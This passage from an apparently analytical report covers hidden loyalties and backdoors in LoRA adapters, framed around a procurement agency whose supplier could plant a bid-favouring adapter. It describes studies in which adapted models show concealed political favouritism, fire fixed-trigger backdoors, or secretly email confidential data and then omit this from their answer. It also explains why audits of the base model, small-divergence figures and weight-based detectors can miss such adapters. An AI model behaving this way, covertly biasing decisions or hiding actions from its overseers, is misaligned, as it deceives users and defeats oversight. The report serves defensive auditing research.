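|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These figures come from 15 conversations in total. They measure how often a top rating was correct, not how many harmful conversations the monitor missed. A random sample of 100 conversations should contain about twelve, six and three harmful ones respectively, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to between a third and a half of them. Catching that many would usually be enough, because a reviewer who finds one has grounds to investigate the rest. But if only one conversation in a thousand taught the loyalty, a sample of 100 would contain none of them nine times out of ten.

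The harmful conversations were also blatant. Lamerton and Roger point out that nobody could have an innocent reason for training a model on practical advice for political violence. A conversation in which an assistant scores one contractor's bid slightly above another's would probably get the lowest rating. Lamerton and Roger also warn that more sophisticated training data might escape such a monitor entirely. Any monitor also needs access to the data, which in the agency's case belongs to the supplier.

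### Fixed phrases compared with flexible conditions

Lamerton and Roger also trained a plain backdoor into the same 7-billion-weight model with the same LoRA settings. Whenever the user wrote an odd sentence about being fed up with a sunset, the model declared its love for the politician. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the narrow loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to reach its 70%. At first the model also declared its love in up to 21% of replies to other messages, but further training reduced this to 1%.

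They conclude that the loyalty was slow to learn because the behaviour is complex, not because LoRA is a poor way to teach it. The comparison shows that LoRA can teach a simple backdoor quickly, but not whether LoRA slows down the learning of a complex loyalty. Testing that would require training the same loyalty with full fine-tuning, which they don't report doing.

Other researchers have also found fixed triggers easy to install. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), for example, reports that poisoned training data can reliably plant a backdoor in an adapter. A supplier who used a fixed trigger, such as a reference number in the favoured bid, would therefore face little technical difficulty. Training the adapter to recognise suitable occasions without a marker would take more work and be less reliable.

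### An adapter that sends email

The loyalties described so far affect only what the model writes, but a model that can use tools can also do harm that never appears in its answer. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, demonstrated this for the security company Origin with a Qwen-2.5 model of half a billion weights. The model plays an assistant at a drug company and can send email. When a researcher asks for help with a document that contains confidential data, the adapted model emails the data to an outside address, then gives a helpful answer that doesn't mention the email. The address is stored in the adapter's weights, and nobody types it during the conversation. The email tool was a dummy, so no data left the machine.

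In September 2026 Red Hat repeated the demonstration on the vLLM server with four prompts. The model leaked nothing without the adapter. With the adapter, it handled an ordinary email and a public question correctly but leaked the data in both confidential cases. Red Hat describes the backdoor as selective, but two harmless prompts are too few to establish this, because a backdoor that misfired on half of all harmless requests would still have a 25% chance of staying inactive on both.

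The two demonstrations are not independent either, because Kaplan and Red Hat print the same private reasoning and leaked message, word for word, for the same test prompt. The model seems to respond to varied situations with something close to a script, filling in details from the document. Under the research agenda's classification, it would be fairly broad in activation and narrow in action.

Both companies also sell protection against the problem, which is a reason to be careful with their broader claims. Origin's product records what AI agents do on a user's computer, and Kaplan concludes that watching a model's actions is the only remaining way to catch such a backdoor. Red Hat's article recommends controls in its own software for running models. These commercial interests don't make the demonstrations false, and Kaplan has published the model for anyone to try in a browser.

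Kaplan's argument applies well to stolen data, because an email to a strange address is a separate event that an operator who logs every use of the email tool can find later. It applies much less well to the agency. If an adapter lowers a rival's score by three points, the only action to log is the scoring the clerk asked for.

### Ten small loyalties with matched controls

A bias in how a model presents a subject is closer to the agency's problem than incitement or theft is. In *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, xero91 published ten adapters with such a bias for the Qwen-2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights. They come from a hackathon, a short research competition, that was inspired by the paper by Kwon and colleagues, according to *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI*. Four adapters favour a country, two a company, two an ideology, one a political leader and one an executive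 at an AI company. Each presents a narrow topic in its principal's favour without disclosing the loyalty.

Most usefully, xero91 trained a matched control for each adapter in the same way but without the loyalty. All fine-tuning changes a model somewhat, so a difference between an adapted model and its base could have nothing to do with a loyalty. A difference between the loyal adapter and its control is much more likely to come from the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger compared their adapted models mainly with the untrained base. The agency would have the same difficulty, since it would have no version of the supplier's adapter without the loyalty to compare with.

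The reported activation rates run from 50% to 100%, and none of the ten adapters favoured the wrong principal in testing. The best black-box method for each adapter detected its loyalty 20% to 80% of the time. Nobody appears to have reviewed the work. The published table gives no sample sizes, but every activation rate is a multiple of one twelfth and every detection rate is a multiple of one fifth, which suggests 12 activation tests and 5 detection attempts for each adapter.

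The selectivity column also seems to measure something different from Lamerton and Roger's. In every row, it matches the share of all activations that were correct. For example, one adapter loyal to a country has an activation rate of 0.917 and a selectivity of 0.733. Those figures would fit 11 correct activations in 12 tests and four incorrect ones elsewhere, since 11 out of 15 is 0.733. On this reading, the adapter loyal to the AI executive showed its bias in all 12 conversations where it should have and in 12 where it shouldn't. The ten adapters are therefore good for testing detection methods, but their rates are weak evidence of how well such loyalties work.

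### How much an adapter can hold

All of these behaviours fit into a small file. Red Hat's adapter takes up 35 megabytes and holds 8.8 million numbers, 1.75% as many as its base model. Lamerton and Roger, xero91 and Red Hat all report adapters of rank 16, and none reports testing a lower one, so a much lower rank may be enough for a loyalty. Thinking Machines found that rank 1 was enough for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems (see the first section). A rank-1 version of Red Hat's adapter would hold about 550,000 numbers.

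Evidence on simple preferences comes from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait, such as a liking for cats, from another model's output that seems to have nothing to do with it. The study uses a standard piece of mathematics, the singular value decomposition, to split each adapter's update into separate parts:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

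Each part detects one feature of the input x and pushes the output in one direction. vᵢᵀx measures how strongly the feature is present, uᵢ is the direction of the push, and σᵢ sets its strength. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest, so keeping only the first leaves a rank-1 update. In adapters with a rank below 64, the first part alone reproduced most of the trait. For cats and eagles, most of the effect remained when the adapter was active only at the model's name, "Qwen". The effect disappeared when the adapter was active everywhere except at that word.

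A liking for cats is simpler than a loyalty with an activation condition, so this doesn't show that a narrow loyalty would fit into rank 1. But rank limits an adapter less than it seems to. An adapter like Red Hat's changes seven matrices in every layer, each with its own features and directions, and every layer builds on the results of the one before. The base model can also already recognise a politician's name or an angry user, so the adapter only has to connect them to a new response.

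If this is right, the complexity of a loyalty depends more on the base model's ability than on the adapter's size. Lamerton and Roger's results give this only mixed support. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations at all three model sizes, although the largest model has 21 times as many weights as the smallest. In their earlier version, however, they read the conversations and found the loyalty hard to attribute to the particular politician in the smaller models, but clearer in the largest.

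### Broad loyalties and deployed products

None of these studies shows a model that works out for itself how to serve a principal. In Lamerton and Roger's models, the activation condition is flexible but the behaviour is always of one kind, and the researchers tested only for that behaviour. If a model had helped the politician in a way nobody had trained, such as by writing a kinder summary of his record, they wouldn't have counted it.

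The available evidence suggests the loyalties don't extend far beyond the kinds of conversations used to train them. The rate of loyal behavior fell from about 70% in the researchers' test conversations to between 40% and 50% in Petri's, even though Petri had been given the principal and the condition. For the three adapters trained on diluted data, the rate fell from around 60% to zero for two and 15% for the other. So Petri sometimes missed the loyalty because it wasn't active, and a loyalty this fragile would also fail to appear in many real conversations where the principal needed it.

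Lamerton and Roger think that an attacker with more resources and better data could close the gap. The loyalty would then do more harm, but auditors would also have more chances to see it, and Lamerton and Roger suggest that loyalties that generalise better may be easier to detect. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger. This matters a great deal for broad loyalties but less for the agency, whose bids all follow the same forms, so a supplier could train an adapter on the kind of document it will later process.

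The models are also modest in size. The largest one with a hidden loyalty, from AuditBench, has 70 billion weights, less than half as many as GPT-3. The researchers treat the worst cases as a future problem. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon* describes a research project, led by the two, that aims to prepare for a time when catastrophic secret loyalties become possible.

These studies also don't report a deliberate secret loyalty in an adapter that customers were using. Kaplan looked for public evidence that any state supplies its AI companies with a ready-made backdoor adapter and found none. xAI says the closest deployed case mentioned so far, Grok 4's tendency to consult Musk's views, was unintended. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, people who download adapters from public sites often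 deploy them after at most a quick check.

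## What an audit of the base model shows about the adapted model

An official at the agency could defend the supplier's service with an argument in four steps:

1. The auditors found no hidden loyalty in the base model.
2. Their tests covered the kinds of documents that the staff will give it.
3. The supplier's server holds exactly the files that the auditors tested.
4. The answers that the staff read come from those files alone.

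If all four statements were true, the staff would have good reason to trust the answers. The auditors may have missed something, and no set of tests covers every document, but more testing would help with both. The agency can check the files by comparing digests, which are short cryptographic fingerprints that change if any byte of the file changes. It should also make sure that the supplier runs the model in the same mode as the auditors did. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares Qwen3 with its "thinking" mode on and off, and reports that safety can change with the mode even when the weights stay the same.

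The claim that the answers come from those files alone is false whenever the supplier attaches an adapter. The auditors tested W₀, but the staff get their answers from W₀ + (α/r)BA. More testing of the base model can't fix this. Even if the auditors had given it every possible document and judged every answer fair, the supplier could train an adapter the next day without the auditors knowing.

Even an honest company's adapter can change things the company didn't intend, though it's a fair guess that the average adapter is a modest addition that leaves the model behaving much like its base. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, with and without public adapters on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The base model solved 70.7% of them. It solved 66.0% with an adapter for harder mathematics and 65.4%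 with one for general language tasks. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so both drops are probably real.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a similar problem with safety, where small models become less safe after fine-tuning for particular tasks. Its sample deliberately includes some models that were made unsafe on purpose, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is among ordinary models. In any case, the official's reply assumes that the supplier is honest, and the agency paid for an audit to avoid relying on assumptions like that.

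### A toy adapter

The simplest useful example is a model with a single matrix and inputs of two numbers. Let the first number be the merit of a bid, and let the second be 1 if the bid comes from a certain contractor and 0 if it doesn't. The base matrix W₀ is the identity, which returns every input unchanged:

W₀x = x

The adapter has rank 1. It detects one feature of the input, a = (0, 1), and pushes the output in one direction, b = (3, 0). The adapted model computes

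Wx = x + b(a·x)

where a·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so here it simply picks out the second number.

| Input | Base model's output | Adapted model's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |

The adapter adds three points of merit to every bid from the favoured contractor and leaves all other bids unchanged. An audit of the base model would not find this even if it tested every possible pair of numbers. An audit of the adapted model could also miss it if the auditors tested only bids from other firms, whose second number is 0, because the two models agree exactly on those inputs.

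Real matrices work the same way on a larger scale. In a layer that takes 4,096 numbers, a rank-16 adapter detects 16 features, one for each row of A. Any input that scores zero on all 16 passes through as if the adapter weren't there. If the 16 features are independent, these inputs form a space of 4,096 − 16 = 4,080 dimensions, so the adapter doesn't respond to changes along more than 99% of the dimensions of the input space.

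An input in a random direction will almost never score exactly zero on all 16 features, so the adapter doesn't leave 99% of inputs unaffected. On average, about 0.4% (16/4,096) of the input's squared length lies along the directions that the adapter detects, so the adapter changes the output slightly. Inputs in a trained model also aren't random, and training tends to produce features that matter for the behaviour being taught.

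Real networks also have many matrices. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 to which Aharon and colleagues' adapters can attach, which makes 3,584 features at rank 16. A piece of text is only certain to pass through the whole model unaffected by the adapter if it scores zero on every feature at every word. Once one layer's output changes, the later layers receive different inputs. The attention layers, which let the model use earlier words when it processes later ones, also carry the change forward through the text. And the model generates each word of its answer from the words before it, so one different word may change the rest of the answer.

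Most small changes still don't affect the output, because a slight shift in the probabilities usually leaves the same word on top. The exceptions are close decisions. Suppose the model is about to name the better of two bids and gives the first a probability of 52.5% and the second 47.5%. An adapter that swaps these two figures has barely changed the model, but if the server always picks the most likely word, the second contractor now wins.

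### What a small average divergence leaves open

The supplier could reassure the agency with a measurement such as a low average divergence between the base and adapted models. But Lamerton and Roger measured averages between 0.0019 and 0.0043 nats for adapters that contained a loyalty. In the example of the two bids, the divergence at the deciding word is 0.005 nats, only slightly above the highest of those averages. So a model could stay about that close to its base at every word and still reverse the closest decisions.

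A loyalty can also concentrate its effect on a few words. Take a word that the base model is almost certain to write, and suppose the adapter cuts its probability to about 5%. That is a divergence of 3 nats, since e⁻³ is about 0.05. If this happens at one token in 100,000 and the models agree everywhere else, the average is

3/100,000 = 0.00003 nats

which is less than 2% of the smallest figure that Lamerton and Roger reported. At 500 tokens per recommendation, 100,000 tokens is 200 recommendations, and in one of them the adapter has changed a word that the base model was sure of. If that word was the winner's name, it may be the only one that anybody cared about.

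A low average divergence limits how often large changes can occur. The divergence at a token can't be negative, so an average of 0.0043 nats means that at most one token in about 700 can diverge by 3 nats or more. But if each recommendation is 500 tokens long, about seven in ten could still contain one such token. The average also applies only to the text it was measured on. Lamerton and Roger used ordinary chat, which probably contains very few bids for government contracts.

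A small divergence does not always limit the average damage either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a theorem about heavy-tailed quantities, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. The distribution of any such quantity can be changed so that its average exceeds any chosen target, while its divergence from the original stays as small as you like. The paper is about training with imperfect rewards, but the theorem applies equally to money lost through bad advice.

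Suppose that the loss from an answer exceeds t dollars with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. The average loss is then $2, and a loss above a million dollars happens once in a trillion answers. If the chance of such a loss rises to one in 100,000 and everything else stays in proportion, the average loss rises to about $22, but the divergence, in the form that the theorem uses, is only about 0.00015 nats. Lamerton and Roger's formula puts the base model first in the divergence, which gives an even smaller figure, about 0.00001 nats.

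The theorem proves only that such a change exists. Ordinary training may never produce it, but someone who wanted to plant a loyalty would look for this kind of change. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the quantity is light-tailed, a small enough divergence keeps the average close to its original value. That result probably fits the agency better, because the size of its largest contract limits how much one bad recommendation can cost.

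However, the guarantee depends on the divergence over a whole answer, which is the sum of the divergences at each token. If an average of 0.0043 nats per token held across a 500-token answer, the total would be 2.15 nats, and an answer written by the base model would typically be more than eight times as likely under the base model as under the adapted one. A supplier that quotes only the per-token figure makes the two models look much closer than they are.

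### What the size of an update can guarantee

The agency could instead ask for a limit on the update itself. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen an input. In the toy example the update's spectral norm is 3, because it turns (0, 1), which has length 1, into (3, 0). For any input, the adapter can't move the output by more than three times the input's length. Unlike the results of questioning the model, this guarantee covers documents that nobody has tested.

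A limit on how much an adapter can change the output would be very useful if it held for the whole model. Before choosing a word, a model gives every candidate a raw score, which it then converts into a probability. If an adapter could move no score by more than 0.01, it could change the gap between two candidates by at most 0.02, so it could reverse only choices whose scores were closer than that. The two bids at 52.5% and 47.5% have raw scores about 0.1 apart, so the adapter could not reverse their order.

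A guarantee has to allow for the worst case, in which every later layer enlarges the change it receives as much as it can. Over 32 layers, a change could grow by a factor of 21 if each layer enlarged it by a factor of 1.1, and by a factor of over four billion if each layer doubled it. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) bounds the effect of changed weights by multiplying through the layers in this way. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) also uses a product, but of the relative changes in each layer.

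Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, illustrate how severe this problem can be. They trained language models with a known limit on how much a change in the input can change the output. With a limit below 10, their 145-million-weight model predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time. An ordinary model of the same kind reached 39.4%, and to match that accuracy they had to let the limit rise to 10²⁶⁴. The same problem affects adapters, because a change in an early layer's weights reaches the later layers as a change in their input.

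A limit of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to be a useful guarantee. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest number inside the model was 160. The limit is so loose because it assumes that every layer enlarges the change as much as it can, which doesn't seem to happen in practice. A supplier therefore can't use such a limit to prove that an adapter is harmless, and a large limit doesn't mean that the adapter is harmful.

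The agency can learn something from an adapter's size when it is close to zero. Aharon and colleagues measured total size as the square root of the sum of the squared entries in an adapter's updates. One public adapter for programming had a total size of 0.02, and attaching it changed test scores by less than half a point. But among adapters that had a noticeable effect, size was a poor guide to how large the effect was. The mathematics adapter had a size of 16.6 and the general language adapter only 1.07, yet the two lowered the GSM8K score by about the same amount. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) makes the same point about backdoors, which can be "behaviorally loud yet geometrically faint".

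### What the base audit is still good for

The audit of the base model is still useful, mainly as a reference. Suppose the adapted model gives one contractor's bids 82 points on average and its rivals' bids 74. The contractor may simply write better bids. But if the base model gives the same bids 75 and 74, then seven points of the eight-point gap come from the adapter, and the agency can ask the supplier why. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) also uses the base model as a reference, giving an automated auditor both models and the training data and having it rate the risk from 0 to 10.

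Such a comparison can mislead if the base model is already biased. If the base model favoured the contractor by eight points and the adapter changed nothing, the comparison would show no difference, but the staff would still get biased answers. The base audit guards against this if the auditors examined the right version. In a random sample of 80 public adapters, Aharon and colleagues found a base-model mismatch in 66% of those they could load.

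An audit of the base model can also show which abilities an adapter could use. A small adapter can most easily connect abilities that the model already has, so it helps to know, for example, whether the base model can recognise a contractor by its writing style. If it can, deleting the bidders' names won't protect the agency. Some risk remains even if it can't, because an adapter can teach a model new things or bring out what it doesn't normally reveal. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) examines a privacy risk of this kind by training new LoRA adapters on a frozen model to recover information that the model holds.

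Because the base weights don't change, one audit and one digest of them can serve every adapter that uses them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that relies on this when verifying how a company fine-tuned a model. The system stores the base weights once, reloads them for each check, and stores only the small adapter matrices separately. A company with 500 adapters on one base model could audit the base once and put the rest of its effort into the adapters.

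A base model can also contain behaviour that appears only after somebody changes its weights, so *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) recommends that audits include some test fine-tuning.

### Several adapters at once

So far the staff's answers have come from the base model and one adapter, but some systems combine several. The matrix is then

W = W₀ + c₁B₁A₁ + c₂B₂A₂ + … + cₙBₙAₙ

where each c sets the strength of one adapter and includes its α/r. Two rank-16 adapters together can form an update of rank 32. A strength can even be negative, which reverses an adapter's effect on the matrix. In the toy example, a strength of −1 would take three points away from the contractor instead of adding them.

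Operators can already combine adapters with ordinary tools. Debian's manual page for llama-server, a program that runs language models, lists options for attaching several adapters and setting an adapter's strength. Predibase's *Merging Adapters* explains how the company's LoRAX server can combine several for a single request. Operators usually have a harmless reason for doing this, such as getting one model to handle several kinds of task.

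Testing each adapter separately isn't enough to predict what the combination will do. When Aharon and colleagues added four adapters at full strength, the model's score fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on GSM8K and from 62.8% to 44.5% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At half strength, the scores were 70.5% and 56.1%.

Used alone, three of the adapters changed the GSM8K score by −4.7, −5.3 and +1.6 points, and the fourth made little difference. These changes add up to a loss of about 8 points, not far from the 10 that the researchers measured, so simple addition works fairly well at full strength. The loss at half strength should then be 4 or 5 points, but it was only 0.2.

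An operator can change the strengths at which the adapters are applied without changing any of the files. An inspector would then find that every digest matches the approved list, even though the staff are using a model that nobody has tested.

### Backdoors that survive merging

A backdoor can still work after its adapter is merged with a harmless one. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LoRATK* by merging task adapters with adapters that contained fixed-trigger backdoors, which made the model drop its safety refusals, answer negatively, or refuse ordinary requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 87.5 on eight common-sense reasoning tests with task adapters alone. After plain merging, it averaged 85.9 and the backdoor worked 55% of the time. The backdoor's success rate ranged from 34% to 96.5%, depending on which matrices the adapters changed.

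Other ways of merging kept more of the backdoor. The table gives the results for the two methods that Liu and colleagues judged best. They tested Mistral with a different kind of trigger, so the results for the two models aren't directly comparable.

| Base model | Test | Score with the task adapter alone | Score after merging | Backdoor success after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Common-sense reasoning | 87.5 | 84.7–84.8 | 95.8% |
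| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical questions | 65.0 | 62.5–62.7 | 98.0–98.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Short programs | 43.7 | 34.0–34.9 | 99.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Common-sense reasoning | 86.2 | 84.4–85.7 | 72.6–83.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Medical questions | 60.0 | 53.3–57.5 | 98.7–99.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Short programs | 34.3 | 19.7–26.3 | 98.5–99.4% |

Merging the adapters lowered common-sense reasoning scores by at most three points, and Llama still scored far above the 70.4 it got with no adapter. A user who judged the adapter by its usefulness would have kept it. Programming scores fell much further, by about a fifth on Llama and up to two fifths on Mistral, and a careful buyer with the original adapter for comparison would probably have noticed the drop.

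These results are about fixed triggers. Lamerton and Roger found that a conditional loyalty took far more training than a backdoor. It may also be more fragile when merged with other adapters. Liu and colleagues didn't test a conditional loyalty, and they warn against generalising to other kinds of backdoor without proper evaluation. Still, the agency can't count on merging to remove hidden behaviour.

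Merging adapters also makes it harder to find out who was responsible for a behaviour. *Compress then Merge* (2026), which proposes a way of turning several adapters into one, acknowledges that merging can obscure which data or provider a behaviour came from. If "tender-forms" were a mixture of adapters from three companies, the agency could discover that it favours a contractor and still not know which company to ask. Adapters that are harmless alone can also be harmful when combined, according to *Colluding LoRA* (2026).

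### Testing only the combinations in use

Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible. A service with 500 adapters has

500 × 499/2 = 124,750

different pairs, and more than 20 million groups of three. If testers held 200 conversations with each adapter alone, they would need 100,000. The pairs would take almost 25 million, and that is at a single setting of the strengths. With three possible strengths for each adapter, every pair becomes nine different models. The public supply is larger still: Liu and colleagues counted 848 adapters on Hugging Face for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone in May 2025, which makes 359,128 pairs.

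A service doesn't need to test all of these combinations, because it can refuse any it hasn't tested. Many services never combine adapters. For example, vLLM applies one adapter to each request, and SGLang's *LoRA Serving* describes a similar arrangement, in which each input comes with the name of one adapter. A company with 500 adapters and 20 useful combinations would have 520 things to test, and the other 124,730 or more pairs would never reach a user.

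Each entry in the list of approved combinations needs the digests of the base model and every adapter, the adapters' strengths and the merging method, since a change in any of these can produce a different model. vLLM lets an operator list the Hugging Face repositories from which the server may fetch adapters, but this doesn't show that anybody has tested them. If an adapter appears in eight approved combinations, a new version of it requires nine new tests, one for the adapter alone and one for each combination.

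The list also has to bind the people who run the server. A company guarding against careless staff or outside adapters can enforce such a list on its own machines. The agency is in a weaker position because the supplier would both keep the list and decide whether to follow it.

The agency's case is otherwise simple because it uses the model for only one job. Its list could have a single entry, the approved base model with one version of "tender-forms" at a fixed strength. Somebody would still have to test the two together, because the auditors of the base model never did.

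## Screening an adapter before it is attached

The agency could ask the supplier for the "tender-forms" file before anybody loads it onto a server. A virus scan would show whether the file contains malicious code, but it would miss a hidden loyalty, which is stored in the adapter's ordinary numbers. To look for a loyalty, the agency can analyse those numbers directly or attach the adapter to the base model on an isolated machine and test the combined model with prompts. Researchers have tried both approaches on adapters with fixed triggers and often got near-perfect results, but the results get much worse when the base model, trigger or training method differs from the examples used to build the detector.

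### Reading the numbers in the file

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs only the adapter file, so an inspector can use it without knowing the trigger, seeing the training data or running the model. It relies on the idea that a backdoor teaches a model something unusually simple. An adapter that links one trigger to one response may put most of its strength into a single part of its update, while an adapter that learns a varied task may spread its strength more evenly.

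The detector first multiplies B by A to rebuild the update at a matrix. It then computes the update's singular values, σ₁ to σᵣ, the strengths of its separate parts. Two of its statistics describe how unequal these strengths are. If πᵢ is the share of the total that belongs to part i, the concentration E and the entropy H are

E = σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

H = −Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ

Compare two rank-4 updates whose singular values both add up to 8:

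| Singular values | Concentration | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 1.07 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 1.39 |

The entropy of the first update is −(0.625 ln 0.625 + 3 × 0.125 ln 0.125) = 0.29 + 0.78 = 1.07. The second update has four equal shares, so its entropy is ln 4 = 1.39, the maximum for four values. Under the researchers' theory, a backdoored adapter should look more like the first update.

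The other three statistics are σ₁ itself, the overall size of the update across all its entries, and the update's kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. The detector computes all five for each of the four matrices in an attention layer, the query, key, value and output matrices. This gives 20 numbers per adapter, which a logistic regression combines into a score between 0 and 1:

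score = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), where t = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₀z₂₀ + b

Here z₁ to z₂₀ are the 20 statistics on a common scale. The researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples, so that backdoored adapters score high and benign ones low. They then choose a threshold, and the detector flags any adapter that scores above it.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a separate detector for each of three small models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They fitted each detector on 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters. The benign adapters were trained on eight public datasets covering tasks such as mathematics, programming and following instructions. In the training data for the backdoored adapters, 1% to 5% of examples contained one of two fixed triggers. Each detector correctly classified all 100 new adapters it was tested on, 50 benign and 50 backdoored.

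No single statistic was that reliable. A score's AUC, or "area under the curve", measures how well it separates two groups. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 1 means that every backdoored adapter scores above every benign one, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means that the order is exactly reversed. Averaged over the four matrices, the size of the update had an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.61, depending on the model, and concentration had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83. The best statistic was concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma.

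In some adapters the researchers could even see what the backdoor did. The strongest part of one matrix in the Llama adapters pushed the model towards certain tokens, and the researchers listed the top 20. The backdoor made the model write "HACKED". When 5% of the training examples were poisoned (carried the trigger and the planted response), a token that begins that word ranked about fifth on average. At 1% it was usually missing. An inspector at the agency could look for bidders' names in the same way, but finding none would be only weak evidence that the adapter doesn't favour a bidder, since this method often failed even on a crude backdoor.

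### How much a perfect score proves

A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 benign adapters may still raise some on the next 50. If its true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in 50 independent tests is (1 − p)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

At 95% confidence, the test rules out only false-alarm rates above 5.8%. By the same calculation for the 50 backdoored adapters, the detector's true miss rate could also be as high as 5.8%.

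For a company with 500 adapters, one of them backdoored, a rate of 5.8% would mean about 29 false alarms. Even if the detector also flagged the backdoored adapter, only one flag in 30 would be correct. The agency has a single adapter to check, so a false alarm would lead to one unnecessary investigation. To bring the bound down to 1%, the researchers would have needed to test 299 benign adapters without a false alarm.

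The calculation also assumes that the screened adapters resemble the test adapters. The backdoored test adapters had the same two triggers as the training examples, and the benign ones came from four of the same eight datasets. The test therefore covered only new samples of familiar kinds of adapter, which do not include adapters for procurement forms. The test adapters also seem to have changed only one late layer of the model, whereas Red Hat's demonstration adapter changes every layer.

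### New models, new ranks and new triggers

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a May 2026 preprint by Travis Lelle, tested adapters that change every layer and are meant to detect prompt injections, messages that try to override an AI system's instructions. Lelle added poisoned examples to 546 ordinary training examples. In each poisoned example, an injection followed a citation of a particular internet standard and was labeled "benign".

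An adapter for the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, trained with 25 poisoned examples (about 4% of the total), let through every injection that carried the citation. It still classified 96% of ordinary messages correctly, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. With ten poisoned examples, the backdoor almost never worked. The 7-billion-weight version of Qwen learned it more easily, reaching a 96% success rate with 15 poisoned examples.

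Lelle then looked for signs of the backdoor in the adapters' weights. Each adapter changes 196 matrices. Lelle measured the size of the update to each matrix, adjusted it for the matrix's dimensions, and calculated how much the sizes varied within the adapter. This takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. For the smaller Qwen model, the sizes varied more in each of the 30 backdoored adapters than in any of the four clean ones, though the closest backdoored and clean adapters differed by only about 1%. The table compares this statistic with the average size of an adapter's updates for three models.

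| Base model | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | AUC of the variation in size | AUC of the average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 4 | 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 4 | 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.000 |

An AUC of 0.65 on the larger Qwen model means the statistic correctly ordered 49 of the 76 possible pairs of one clean and one backdoored adapter (4 × 19). None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried did better than 0.70. Training starts from random numbers in the matrix A, and on this model a different random start changed the variation more than the backdoor did. More clean adapters wouldn't solve this, because the ranges for clean and backdoored adapters overlap almost completely.

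The perfect result for Llama is weak evidence. Three backdoored adapters have a 1 in 20 chance of all scoring above three clean ones by luck, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from. Four of the statistics separated the groups perfectly, but they measure closely related things.

Thresholds also depend on the adapter's rank. Lelle applied the threshold for rank 16 to adapters of other ranks for the same small Qwen model. The threshold missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every adapter, even clean ones, at rank 32. Using a separate threshold for each rank is an easy fix, because an adapter's settings file normally gives its rank, but somebody has to train clean adapters at each rank to find the right threshold.

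The two weight-only studies also disagree about what a backdoor looks like. In Lelle's adapters, measures of concentration detected backdoors little better than chance, and Lelle writes that the theory that a backdoor appears as one dominant part is "decisively rejected". That conclusion is too strong, because entropy in the matrices outside the attention layers reached an AUC of 0.917 and was lower in the backdoored adapters, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues would predict. The two studies used adapters trained for different tasks and on different sets of matrices, so each may have found a pattern specific to its own kind of backdoor.

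Much larger experiments support this reading. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network to distinguish backdoored adapters from the rebuilt updates, without choosing statistics in advance. For each Llama-2-7B adapter, the network's input is 64 updates with over a billion entries in total. They built a collection of 13,300 adapters to train and test such networks, and accuracy was between 98% and 100% on all seven base models they tried. In one test, training on 100 adapters was enough to reach 97% accuracy.

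These figures are for kinds of trigger the network had already seen. Sun and colleagues also trained it on one kind of trigger and tested it on another. The four kinds were a fixed sentence, rare words, a particular sentence structure and a biblical style of writing. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, and guessing would achieve 50%. The exception was a network trained on sentence structure, which got 95% on biblical style.

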